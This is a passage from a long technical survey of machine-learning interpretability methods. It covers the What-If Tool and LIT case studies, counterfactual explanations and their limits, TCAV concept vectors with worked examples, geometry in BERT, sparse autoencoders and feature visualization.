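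A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples into the What-If Tool to study a model already in production. The partial dependence plot for one feature was flat for every example the researcher looked at, although it should have mattered a great deal. The researcher checked the code and found a bug that had, for some time, kept the feature from reaching the model in production.

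In another case in the paper, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's future health measurement from an earlier one. The older version almost always gave higher predictions. The engineer plotted its training data and found that the target value was almost always higher than the initial measurement, which made no sense. The code that prepared the data had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model had learned to predict the earlier one from the later one. The usual error scores had looked reasonable because the same code prepared the test data.

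Both cases are better evidence than most of the case studies that Subramonyam and Hullman reviewed, because the users confirmed their suspicions by finding a specific fault in the code. But two cases don't show how often the tool helps people find such faults, or how often it leads them to suspect faults that don't exist.

The paper's remaining case is harder to interpret. MIT students used more than 150,000 records of Boston police stops to build a linear model that predicted whether officers would search or frisk a person. For many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer's ID and the date and time. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than the person's age, gender or race.

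The distance rule makes this result less surprising. If 500 officers had each made the same number of stops, two random stops would have a 1 in 500 chance of sharing an officer. A different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance, while a mismatch on an evenly split two-way feature would add 0.5, so the search would almost automatically rank stops that differ only in the officer first. The flipped predictions suggest that the model used the officer's ID. To show that the ID mattered most, the students would have to compare how far the score moves when each feature changes.

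They also used the equal-opportunity setting and concluded that Asian people were at a significant disadvantage and Black people at a slight one. But Hardt and colleagues designed that criterion for a desirable outcome, such as a loan, and the positive outcome here was a search. A model that meets the criterion correctly predicts the same share of each group's recorded searches, which does not show whether those searches were fair.

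### The Language Interpretability Tool

An edit to text is harder to define than an edit to a census record, because text has no columns and can be changed in many more ways. In 2020 PAIR and Google's language researchers released the Language Interpretability Tool, or LIT, for models that process text. Sebastian Gehrmann, who helped design LSTMVis, was among its authors. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT as built around three questions: why a model made a prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens under a controlled change in the input.

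One of their case studies uses all three. The model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and the user wants to know whether it can handle negation. To find out when it fails, the user searches the data table for reviews containing "not" and checks the model's accuracy on them in the metrics table. The model classifies all 56 correctly, but a sample this small is still compatible with an error rate of about 5 percent.

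To see why the model made a prediction, the user opens a salience map, which colours each word by its estimated importance. For the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie," the map highlights "not" and "ultimate". The user can then test the importance of these words by editing the review. Removing "not" makes the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" makes it mildly positive. These edits are stronger evidence than the map because the user can see their effect on the output directly. LIT can also generate variants automatically, for instance by substituting words or translating a sentence into another language and back.

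The metrics table showed that a model for working out whom pronouns refer to often failed to link female pronouns to workers in mostly male occupations. Tenney and colleagues tested it on sentences that mention a worker, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. In occupations where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model was right 83 percent of the time when a male pronoun referred to the worker and 37.5 percent of the time when a female pronoun did.

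LIT can also display information from inside the model, so it is not strictly a black-box tool. Some of its salience maps use gradients, like the attributions for the toy network. Others use LIME, which works from outside by removing parts of the input and observing the effect. Another view displays a transformer's attention weights, which determine how much information each position in a text takes from the others. A third shows embeddings, the vectors that represent each text at a given layer, as points in a three-dimensional plot. Texts that the model represents similarly should lie close together, although the projection loses some of the original distances.

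Tenney and colleagues used embeddings to investigate an error in a news summary. The model had written that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". They searched the training data for the 25 examples whose embeddings were most similar at the point of the error. In these examples "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times, which suggests that the model had learned a habitual phrase. To confirm this, they would have needed to retrain the model without such examples and check whether the error disappeared.

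The What-If Tool paper suggested later adding gradients and a method for describing a network's internals through human concepts. LIT now includes both, according to Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool*. Techniques for looking inside networks thus reached a tool for practitioners. This is evidence that research on networks' internals influenced explainable AI, but not of influence the other way. LIT shows attention and embeddings separately and does not trace how neurons combine to produce an answer.

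### Sequence salience for chatbots and other generative models

A film-review classifier gives one label, whereas a chatbot produces a long text from an input, or prompt, that may include instructions, worked examples and several paragraphs of background. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) adapted LIT's word highlighting to these longer inputs and outputs. Minsuk Kahng, who had led the work on ActiVis, was a co-author.

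The user selects part of the model's answer, and the program estimates how much each earlier token contributed to it. A token is a word or piece of a word, which the model represents as a vector. The program computes the gradient of the model's error on the selected text with respect to each vector and reduces it to a single score. One method takes the gradient's length, and another multiplies the gradient by the token's vector, entry by entry, and adds the results. The two methods can disagree. For a token with vector (4, 3) and gradient (3, −4), the first gives a score of 5, while the second gives 4 × 3 + 3 × (−4) = 0.

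Hundreds of coloured word fragments are hard to read, so the program can add up the scores by word, sentence or paragraph. This favours long passages, since thirty tokens scoring 0.1 each add up to 3, more than a single decisive word scoring 2. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that it caused little trouble in the examples they tried.

They illustrate the method with a developer whose model recommends dishes from a menu. A user likes cheese but can't eat eggs, and the model suggests that quiche Lorraine is "worth trying". The developer selects this recommendation and sees strong highlighting on a sentence in one of the prompt's worked examples. That sentence correctly says that onion soup contains onions, which the diner in the example dislikes. The mistake is in the next line, which recommends the soup anyway. The highlighting helps the developer find the right part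 of the prompt, but they still have to read it to find the mistake.

The developer then adds an instruction to be clear about dietary restrictions, and the model answers that the quiche is not suitable. The tool strongly highlights the new instruction. The user can also select an answer the model did not give and look for parts of the prompt that might make that answer more likely.

Another example shows that highlighting can look more sensible without the model's answer improving. A model got an arithmetic problem wrong, and the highlighting was spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt. After the developer removed some calculation notes, the highlighting became concentrated on the numbers that mattered, but the model still got the answer wrong.

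Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most salience methods "do not causally predict model behavior" and present the maps as a guide to what may be important. Some saliency maps are unreliable even for that purpose. Sequence Salience makes it easy to edit the prompt and rerun the model, so users can test more directly whether the highlighted text affects the output.

### Maintenance

The What-If Tool is no longer under regular development. Its latest release, version 1.8.1, came out in October 2021, according to RepositoryStats, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last code update to September 2024. TensorBoard, the Google application that first included it, now lists it as unsupported and directs users to LIT. TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still describes the old version as usable.

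LIT is now called the Learning Interpretability Tool and handles images and tables as well as text. As of July 2026, the newest version was Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), released on 20 December 2024. This suggests that LIT is not under active development, although Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* says a small team is actively developing it.

### Unrealistic inputs, bad advice and hidden mechanisms

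An edit can create a person who could not exist. The age plot in the census walkthrough runs from 17 to 72 and holds everything else fixed, so it may include a widowed 17-year-old with a doctorate. The model had no such people in its training data, so its score for one is little help in judging how it treats real applicants. Some changes are impossible even when the old and new values are both ordinary. InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*, a guide to another counterfactual tool, points out that a 22-year-old cannot become 20.

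Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggest changing related features, such as income and career, together. The What-If Tool's nearest counterfactual is a real record, so it doesn't describe an impossible person. Realism may not matter for finding bugs. If changing a feature never changes the score, the model is probably ignoring that feature, even if the test cases were unrealistic.

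The objection is much more serious for questions about discrimination. If a user changes an applicant's sex from female to male and the score stays the same, the model might still treat women differently, because occupation, working hours and other features can reveal a person's sex. Hardt and colleagues call these redundant encodings, and they are why deleting a sensitive feature does not make a model fair.

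Even a realistic counterfactual may be poor advice. Ana, who got the loan, earned $14,000 more than the rejected applicant, but that doesn't mean the applicant should look for a better-paid job. A new job might shorten the employment record that the lender also considers, or the lender might replace the model in the meantime. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object that people learn from counterfactual explanations where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

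Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, also question whether the distribution of the training data is enough to make different features comparable. The What-If Tool assumes it is. In the loan example, it treats ten years of age and $20,000 of income as equal distances, although a person can't choose to be ten years older. They also warn against assuming that increasing a desirable feature always helps. In Wexler and colleagues' census example, the nearest counterfactual to the person with $3,411 in capital gains had no capital gains. If that person took the comparison as advice, they would give up the gains, although raising them to $20,000 also changed the prediction.

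This criticism assumes that Wachter and colleagues claim more for their method than they do. Their counterfactuals describe the model, which is what a developer looking for faults needs, and don't depend on knowing what causes what in the world. The problem arises when someone gives an applicant the same result as a plan of action. Karimi and colleagues propose looking instead for the smallest set of actions that would lead to a favourable decision, taking into account how each action affects the person's other circumstances. This gives better advice if the causal assumptions are right, but someone has to supply them.

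Different mechanisms can also pass the same tests. Suppose we replace the toy network's hidden neuron with two identical copies, each with an output weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, so no input edit or choice of threshold can distinguish them. Intervening on the hidden neurons can distinguish them. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, setting the original neuron to zero reduces the output from 2 to 0, while setting one of the copies to zero reduces it only to 1.

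Hardt and colleagues prove a related result about fairness tests that use only predictions, outcomes and group membership. Two situations can look identical on every such test even if their features, groups and outcomes depend on each other in different ways, and people might judge one situation fair and the other unfair. Editing inputs gives the user information that these tests leave out, because it shows which features change the score.

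Outside testing can't show that two models always give the same outputs, because nobody can test every input. If they did, the difference between them arguably wouldn't matter to anyone who only receives their decisions. The film-review model might have learned a general rule for negation, or it might have memorized many common phrases containing "not". Either could explain its 56 correct answers and two sensible responses to edits. The two kinds of model would differ on unfamiliar sentences, and someone who knew the mechanism would have a better idea of which sentences to try.

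## Human concepts as directions inside a network

The What-If Tool lets a user edit someone's age because age is a column in the census data, but a photograph contains only pixels, and no single pixel represents stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) looked for such concepts in the network's activations. Its method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space and measures how the output would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. Viégas and Wexler also co-wrote the paper, which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018.

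The usual alternative was a saliency map, which scores the pixels of one picture. To find out whether ears matter to the class "cat", someone would have to look through many maps and form an impression. TCAV lets the user choose a concept and gives one number for the whole class.

### From examples to a concept vector

The user first collects pictures of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. The concept need not be one of the network's labels, and the pictures need not come from its training data. The program records the activations that both sets produce in one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the layer had only two neurons, the classifier's boundary would be a straight line. The **concept activation vector** is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the concept's side.

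The program then takes images of the class in question, here zebras, and computes a directional derivative for each:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for image x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for "zebra". The gradient ∇h shows how fast that score changes with each activation, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that image. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this happens:

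TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons with activations a₁ and a₂. The classifier's boundary is the line 4a₁ + 3a₂ = 10, with the striped pictures above it. The vector (4, 3) is perpendicular to this line, and dividing it by its length of 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The rest of the network computes the zebra score as h = 3a₁ − a₂², whose gradient is (3, −2a₂).

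| Zebra image | Activations | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (3, −2) | 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 |
| B | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 2.4 − 0 = 2.4 |
| C | (1, 3) | (3, −6) | 2.4 − 3.6 = −1.2 |

Two of the three values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67. Moving image A's activations by 0.1 along v changes them to (2.08, 1.06) and raises the zebra score from 5 to about 5.12, which confirms the image's entry in the table.

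The score depends only on the sign of each value. It would still be 0.67 if the value for C were −0.01 instead of −1.2. A high score therefore means that a concept pushes most images the same way, though perhaps very weakly.

Any two sets of pictures will produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. If it doesn't, they discard the concept. Users can also replace the random pictures with pictures of related concepts. For instance, they can train stripes against dots and meshes to find out what stripes contribute beyond being a texture.

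### Zebras, captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two image networks, Inception V3 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). For zebras, the "dotted" concept scored implausibly high in one GoogLeNet layer, but its vectors there failed the significance test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept. The paper plots the scores for each layer as bars but doesn't give their values.

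Some other results suggested bias. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race. With only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, the method also showed that arms mattered to the class "dumbbell". Researchers had noticed a similar link in 2015, when an image they generated for a dumbbell had an arm attached.

The zebra result matches common sense, which is weak support for a method whose users pick concepts they already suspect the network uses. A second experiment had an approximately known answer. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly.

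All four networks recognized cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the score for the picture concept also rose.

They showed 50 online workers saliency maps of the same networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were to each network. One of the two kinds of map used integrated gradients. The workers answered correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. They were not shown TCAV scores, so the experiment is better evidence against the maps than evidence that people understand TCAV.

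The medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 based on photographs of the retina. At level 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. At level 1, the model was also sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2, and it often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the model to give that sign less weight.

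That explanation helps someone who has to decide when to trust the grades. It is also a hypothesis about what causes the errors. A researcher could test it by reducing the activations along the aneurysm vector and counting how many level 1 eyes the model still overgraded.

### What the examples put into the vector

A vector trained on pictures of chief executives may capture something other than being a chief executive. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to such a vector, and the three most similar were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the pictures of executives.

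As another check, they applied feature visualization to the vectors for knitted texture, corgis and huskies. They were thus using a technique for picturing neurons in a method for explaining predictions. The code came from Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert, whom the paper thanks. Olah later led much of the early circuits research. The paper also thanks a "Christopher", presumably Olah, for sharing early work on attribution to meaningful channels, the idea behind semantic dictionaries.

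The random pictures also affect the vector. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained vectors for signs of melanoma, such as irregular blood vessels in a mole. When they used random skin pictures as the contrast, the classifiers were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time. Using pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to 60 to 75 percent. But the vector for regular vessels then resembled the vector for irregular vessels more than it resembled the vector for any other concept, probably because both were trained with the same contrast pictures.

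Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores, even though many scores were consistent across layers and the irregular signs scored high for malignant moles, as a doctor would expect. Matching an expert's expectations is therefore not enough to validate a concept vector, and similar checks would make the retina scores more convincing.

Concepts can also overlap. Suppose a network responds only to triangles, along the direction (1, 0), so its gradient is always (1, 0). If all the red examples happen to be triangles, the classifier may produce (0.6, 0.8) as the vector for "red". The directional derivative is then 0.6 for every image, and red gets a perfect TCAV score even though the network doesn't use colour.

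Nicolson and colleagues produced this error with artificial images in which only triangles could be red. The network's task was to find striped triangles, and "red" got a high score. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle, so it was unlikely to be using colour. In the same kind of data, one shape appeared to help a class in one layer and hurt it in the next, although classifiers could detect the shape in both.

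They recommend comparing concept vectors with each other, testing several layers and mapping which parts of the image a vector depends on. These checks can show the user when to stop, as they did with the melanoma signs, but they can't fix a bad concept.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to guard against. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) constructed vectors that raised or lowered the sensitivities of chosen classes. Because they optimized the vectors directly, their result shows a worst case, not the likely effect of careless picture selection. Still, anyone who publishes a TCAV score should also publish both sets of pictures.

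The user's control over the examples also makes the method suitable for explainable AI. A doctor can define a clinical sign with pictures instead of learning what a particular neuron responds to, and another doctor can look at those pictures and object to the definition.

### Scores that change between runs

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) makes it clearer which TCAV results to trust. It proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector falls in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. Experiments with images, tables and text were consistent with this result. But adding examples often did not make the TCAV score less variable, and a user might still get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

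The cause is the hard cut-off at zero. Suppose the invented layer has a fourth zebra image, D, with activations (2, 2) and gradient (3, −4). One set of random pictures might give the vector (0.81, 0.59), which makes D's value 0.07. Another might give (0.79, 0.61), which makes D's value −0.07. The vector hardly changes, but the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores, much as the original method did. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) change the score so that an image with a value near zero counts as about a half, while one far from zero still counts as nearly 0 or 1. With this score, they prefer to use all the examples for a single, more accurate vector. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Wenkmann and Garreau's is for people who keep the original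 score.

For a strong concept such as stripes in zebras, few images lie near zero, so the old conclusion should still hold. It may not hold for a weak or neutral concept, and a ranking of several middling concepts from one run is not very reliable.

The vector has also become easier to compute, because many researchers now skip the classifier and subtract the average activation of the contrast examples from that of the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau found this method the most stable for a given amount of computing, and *ConEx* (2026) uses it to build saliency maps from concepts. Subtracting averages doesn't solve the problem of overlap, because the average activation for red triangles still reflects their shape as well as their color.

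### Word senses and sentence structure in BERT

In 2019 members of PAIR looked for similar geometry in language. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues, including Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg, studied BERT, a Google transformer whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence.

"Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" (2019) describes a program that fetches 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word and plots the word's vectors, one per sentence, as points on a plane. For "die", three meanings formed separate clusters. Within one cluster, the sentences seemed to be ordered by how many people had died.

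To test the clusters, the researchers averaged the vectors for each known sense of a word and assigned new occurrences to the nearest average. This method got an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense and 70.1 for the same method with an earlier language model, ELMo. They saw the ordering by number of deaths only in the plot and did not measure it.

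They also tested whether word senses occupy a smaller part of the space. A trained linear map that reduced each vector from 768 numbers to 128 kept accuracy at 71.2 percent. A random map of the same size reached 69.6 percent, so most of the information survives almost any such reduction, and the evidence for a special "meaning" subspace is the 1.6-point difference. With 16 numbers, the difference grew to 4.3 points (65.3 against 61.0 percent).

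In another experiment, they used "and" to join two sentences that contained the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". The word's vector moved towards the wrong sense, and was closer to that sense's average 8.2 percent of the time, up from 2.4 percent for the separate sentences. Adding a random sentence had no such effect.

To study grammar, Coenen and colleagues used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. They trained a linear classifier on BERT's attention weights for pairs of words. It detected whether two words were linked with 85.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and identified which of 30 types of link it was with 71.9 percent accuracy. Results varied widely by type, with the classifier finding 97 percent of the objects of prepositions but only 8 percent of the auxiliary verbs.

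John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had already found tree structure in BERT's word vectors. After a suitable linear map, the square of the distance between two words was roughly the number of links between them in the tree. Coenen and colleagues explained why the square is natural. Give every link its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and make each link one unit long. For "The dog chased cats", the positions could be:

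- chased: (0, 0, 0)
- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- cats: (0, 1, 0)
- The: (1, 0, 1)

The path from "The" to "cats" runs through "dog" and "chased" and has three links. The positions of "The" and "cats" differ by (1, −1, 1), so the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between any two words positioned this way equals the number of links between them, whatever the tree.

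Plain distance can't match the number of links between words when a word has three dependents. Each pair of dependents is two links apart, with the shared word halfway between, so the second and third would both have to lie directly opposite the first, at the same point. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a network could build an approximate tree without coordinating the directions of its links.

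This explains why such a layout would be convenient, but BERT follows it only loosely. Coenen and colleagues drew BERT's trees in two dimensions and judged by eye that they looked much like flattened ideal trees. All links in an ideal tree have the same length, but when they measured BERT's links, the average squared length varied from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. They conjecture that grammar and meaning occupy separate subspaces.

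### Readable directions and the network's use of them

None of the BERT experiments changed a vector and observed the model's output, so they leave open whether the model relies on this geometry.

TCAV goes further by taking the directional derivative of the output. According to Schnoor and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy shows whether a layer encodes the concept, while the derivative is meant to show whether the prediction depends on it.

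But a derivative describes only the effect of a tiny step from the current activations. A network might depend heavily on stripes yet classify a very stripy zebra with such high confidence that a few more stripes make no difference. The opposite error is also possible, as the red triangles showed.

Removing the concept would be a more demanding test. For image A in the invented layer, removing the part of the activations along v changes them from (2, 1) to (0.24, −0.32), and the zebra score falls from 5 to about 0.6. A researcher would compare this drop with the effect of removing random directions. However, a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero could never output −0.32, so the network is then responding to a state that no photograph could produce.

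Wenkmann and Garreau note that researchers have also added concept vectors to a language model's activations to steer its text or change traits such as honesty. Successful steering shows that a direction can affect the output, though the model may normally produce the same behaviour in another way. Steering also makes the use of concept vectors similar to the interventions in circuits research. PAIR doesn't deserve sole credit for that connection, because researchers had trained classifiers on activations and found meaningful directions in word vectors before TCAV. Kim and colleagues cite both kinds of work.

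### Concepts that nobody has named

If the zebra network relies partly on a pattern in the mane's outline that people have no word for, TCAV won't find it, because nobody will think to collect examples of it. A high score for stripes doesn't rule out such a pattern, since TCAV scores are not shares of a total.

Whether another method could find the pattern depends on where its concepts come from.

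| Object | What it is | Source of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Single neuron | One axis of the activation space, such as (1, 0) | Training the network; a person names it later |
| Probe | A classifier that reads a property from activations | A person who labels examples |
| Concept vector | The direction across such a classifier's boundary, which TCAV uses to test the output | A person who collects examples |
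| Sparse-autoencoder feature | One of many directions learned from unlabelled activations | Training the autoencoder; a person or language model names it later |

A single neuron might happen to respond to the mane pattern, but it might respond to other things as well, and neurons in BERT have misled researchers who named them from a few examples. A sparse autoencoder is a more systematic way to search. It rewrites the activations x as a list z, often longer than x, and uses z to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes

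‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in z, which leaves most of them at zero for any one input. No term refers to a human concept, so a direction for the mane pattern could appear in the dictionary if it helps to reconstruct many images.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this difference explains the mixed record of sparse autoencoders. When the researcher already knows the concept, simpler methods tend to do better. They cite an evaluation of 113 detection tasks, such as recognizing the names of basketball players, in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did not beat classifiers trained on the model's own activations. In *AxBench* (2025), which used 500 concepts, several simple methods also detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and instructions in the prompt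 steered the model better. The steering result is no longer settled, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Peng and colleagues see an advantage for sparse autoencoders in questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline.

Feature discovery is also partly arbitrary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Researchers often name these features by asking a language model what the texts that activate them most strongly have in common. The model could label an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar word.

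In chess, researchers have searched for concepts without naming them first. Kim and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that concept methods might one day help people learn from networks that outperform them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Kim, tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. They compared sequences of moves in its search and looked for the sparsest vector that satisfied the constraints defining a concept. They kept only vectors that contained information absent from human games and that helped teach another AI system.

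Four leading grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts. In one, most players would continue their attack by capturing on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters found its choices more often than before. They learned from the example positions, without needing a word for the concept, though some of the improvement could have come from practice because the study only compared four players before and after.

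## Pictures of hidden layers: semantic dictionaries and activation atlases

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought to illustrate. During the same years, another group at Google started with a neuron instead. They had a program generate an image that activated it strongly, then looked at the image to find out what the neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains how to make these images. The group then combined them with attribution and interactive charts, and later used them to map an entire layer.

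### Drawing an image that activates a neuron

In feature visualization, the network's weights stay fixed and a program changes the image. The program starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation and η is the step size. The toy network from the first section can serve as an image model with two pixels. Its neuron computes h = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), so the gradient is (2, −3) wherever the neuron is active. If the program starts at (0.1, 0.2), where h is 0.6, a step of 0.1 takes it to (0.3, −0.1) and raises h to 1.9. Further steps make the first pixel brighter and the second darker, which is the pattern the neuron detects. If the program started at (1, 2), where the gradient is zero, the image would not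 change.

Satyanarayan's lecture slides, *Model Interpretability*, show a picture taking shape gradually, at steps 0, 4, 48 and 2,048. The user can maximize a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a layer or the score for a class.

Looking up the photographs that activate the neuron most is simpler, but if every photograph of spray in the collection also contains a hull, they can't show which of the two matters. The program generally draws a hull only if a hull raises the activation.

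Photographs offer more variety than optimization, which usually gives one extreme example. An image optimized to activate one neuron in GoogLeNet seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, with a reward for making them different. Some of these had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with a similar color and texture.

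Without further constraints, the basic recipe mostly produces fine, meaningless noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't occur in photographs. Researchers can reduce this noise by penalizing fine detail, though this also blurs real edges. They can also randomly shift, scale and rotate the image before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes are reinforced. Or they can use a second model, trained on photographs, to restrict the search to realistic images. This gives the most natural pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details came from the network and which from the second model.

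Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly relied on random changes to the image, including shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees, over 2,560 steps. They also adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. They could not tell whether this only sped up the search or also led to different pictures.

Researchers still use the method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to concept vectors and reports that the resulting pictures show exaggerated but recognizable features of each concept. *VITAL* (2025) describes an alternative that generates images whose activations match the distribution produced by real images, instead of maximizing one activation.

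### A cube of activations with a picture for each channel

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined pictures of neurons with information about whether each neuron was active in a particular photograph and whether it affected the label, which the pictures alone don't show. All the paper's examples use GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" describes a layer's activations for one image as a cube whose three dimensions are horizontal position, vertical position and channel. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 500 channels would have 98,000 activations. An analyst can examine a single activation, all the channels at one position, or one channel at every position.

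A **semantic dictionary** pairs each activation with a feature visualization of its neuron and sorts the pairs from strongest activation to weakest. For a position on a puppy's head, the user sees pictures of floppy ears, snouts and fur. In a Google blog post with the same title as the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) contrast "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired".

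The label "floppy ear detector" is convenient but imprecise, because GoogLeNet has several such detectors, which seem to differ in the ear's length, droop and surroundings. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues therefore prefer pictures to words as entries in a semantic dictionary. Some familiar sights also have no common name, such as the column of light where the sun hits rippling water, and a network might learn patterns that people have never needed to describe. For a sound model, the entries could be audio clips.

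The same program can draw one picture for the combined activations at each position. These pictures form a grid that resembles the original photograph, with edges in early layers and ears, snouts and legs in later ones. Drawing cells larger where activations are stronger shows where the network detected the most.

### From an active channel to a label

A channel can be very active without affecting the label. To estimate its effect, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues apply the simple attribution method from the toy network to hidden neurons, using the gradient of the class score:

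attribution = activation × gradient

Suppose a photograph shows a puppy and a kitten, and three channels have these invented values:

| Channel | Activation | Gradient for "Labrador" | Attribution to "Labrador" | Gradient for "tiger cat" | Attribution to "tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Fur | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pointed ear | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

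The fur channel is more active than the pointed-ear channel, but it hardly helps to distinguish the two animals. The floppy-ear channel favours "Labrador" by 3.2 points, and the pointed-ear channel favours "tiger cat" by 3.0. TCAV, which the same article cites as similar work, would use only the gradient if its concept vector pointed along one channel.

In a real layer each channel has an activation at every position, so the multiplication gives a second cube, made of attributions. Adding up one channel's attributions over all positions shows how much that detector contributed. Adding up all channels at one position shows how much that part of the photograph contributed. In either sum, positive and negative contributions can cancel. If the floppy-ear channel contributes 2 on the puppy and −2 on the kitten, its total is zero.

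The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so the user can click on a floppy-ear channel and see which earlier channels contributed to it. In the maps of positions, the GoogLeNet steps that pass on only the largest activation in each small area produced a checkerboard of noise. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues reduced it by spreading the gradient across each area in proportion to the activations, so the cleaner maps no longer follow the network's exact gradient.

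### Fewer, larger groups

Nobody can read 98,000 activations, and even 500 channels are too many. Often, though, several channels are active together in the same places, and an interface can show them as one group. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues find such groups with non-negative matrix factorization. They flatten the cube into a table V, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and look for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

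V ≈ WH, with no negative numbers in W or H

Each row of H is a group, meaning a recipe of channels. Each row of W says how much of each group is present at one position. In this invented example, the puppy group is (2, 1, 0) and the kitten group is (0, 1, 3):

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Pointed ear | Amount of puppy group | Amount of kitten group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's ear | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
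| Puppy's neck | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitten's ear | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Where they touch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Where the animals touch, the activations are the sum of the two groups. The user can look at two pictures, each with a map of where it applies. Fur belongs to both groups, which would be impossible if the channels were divided into separate sets.

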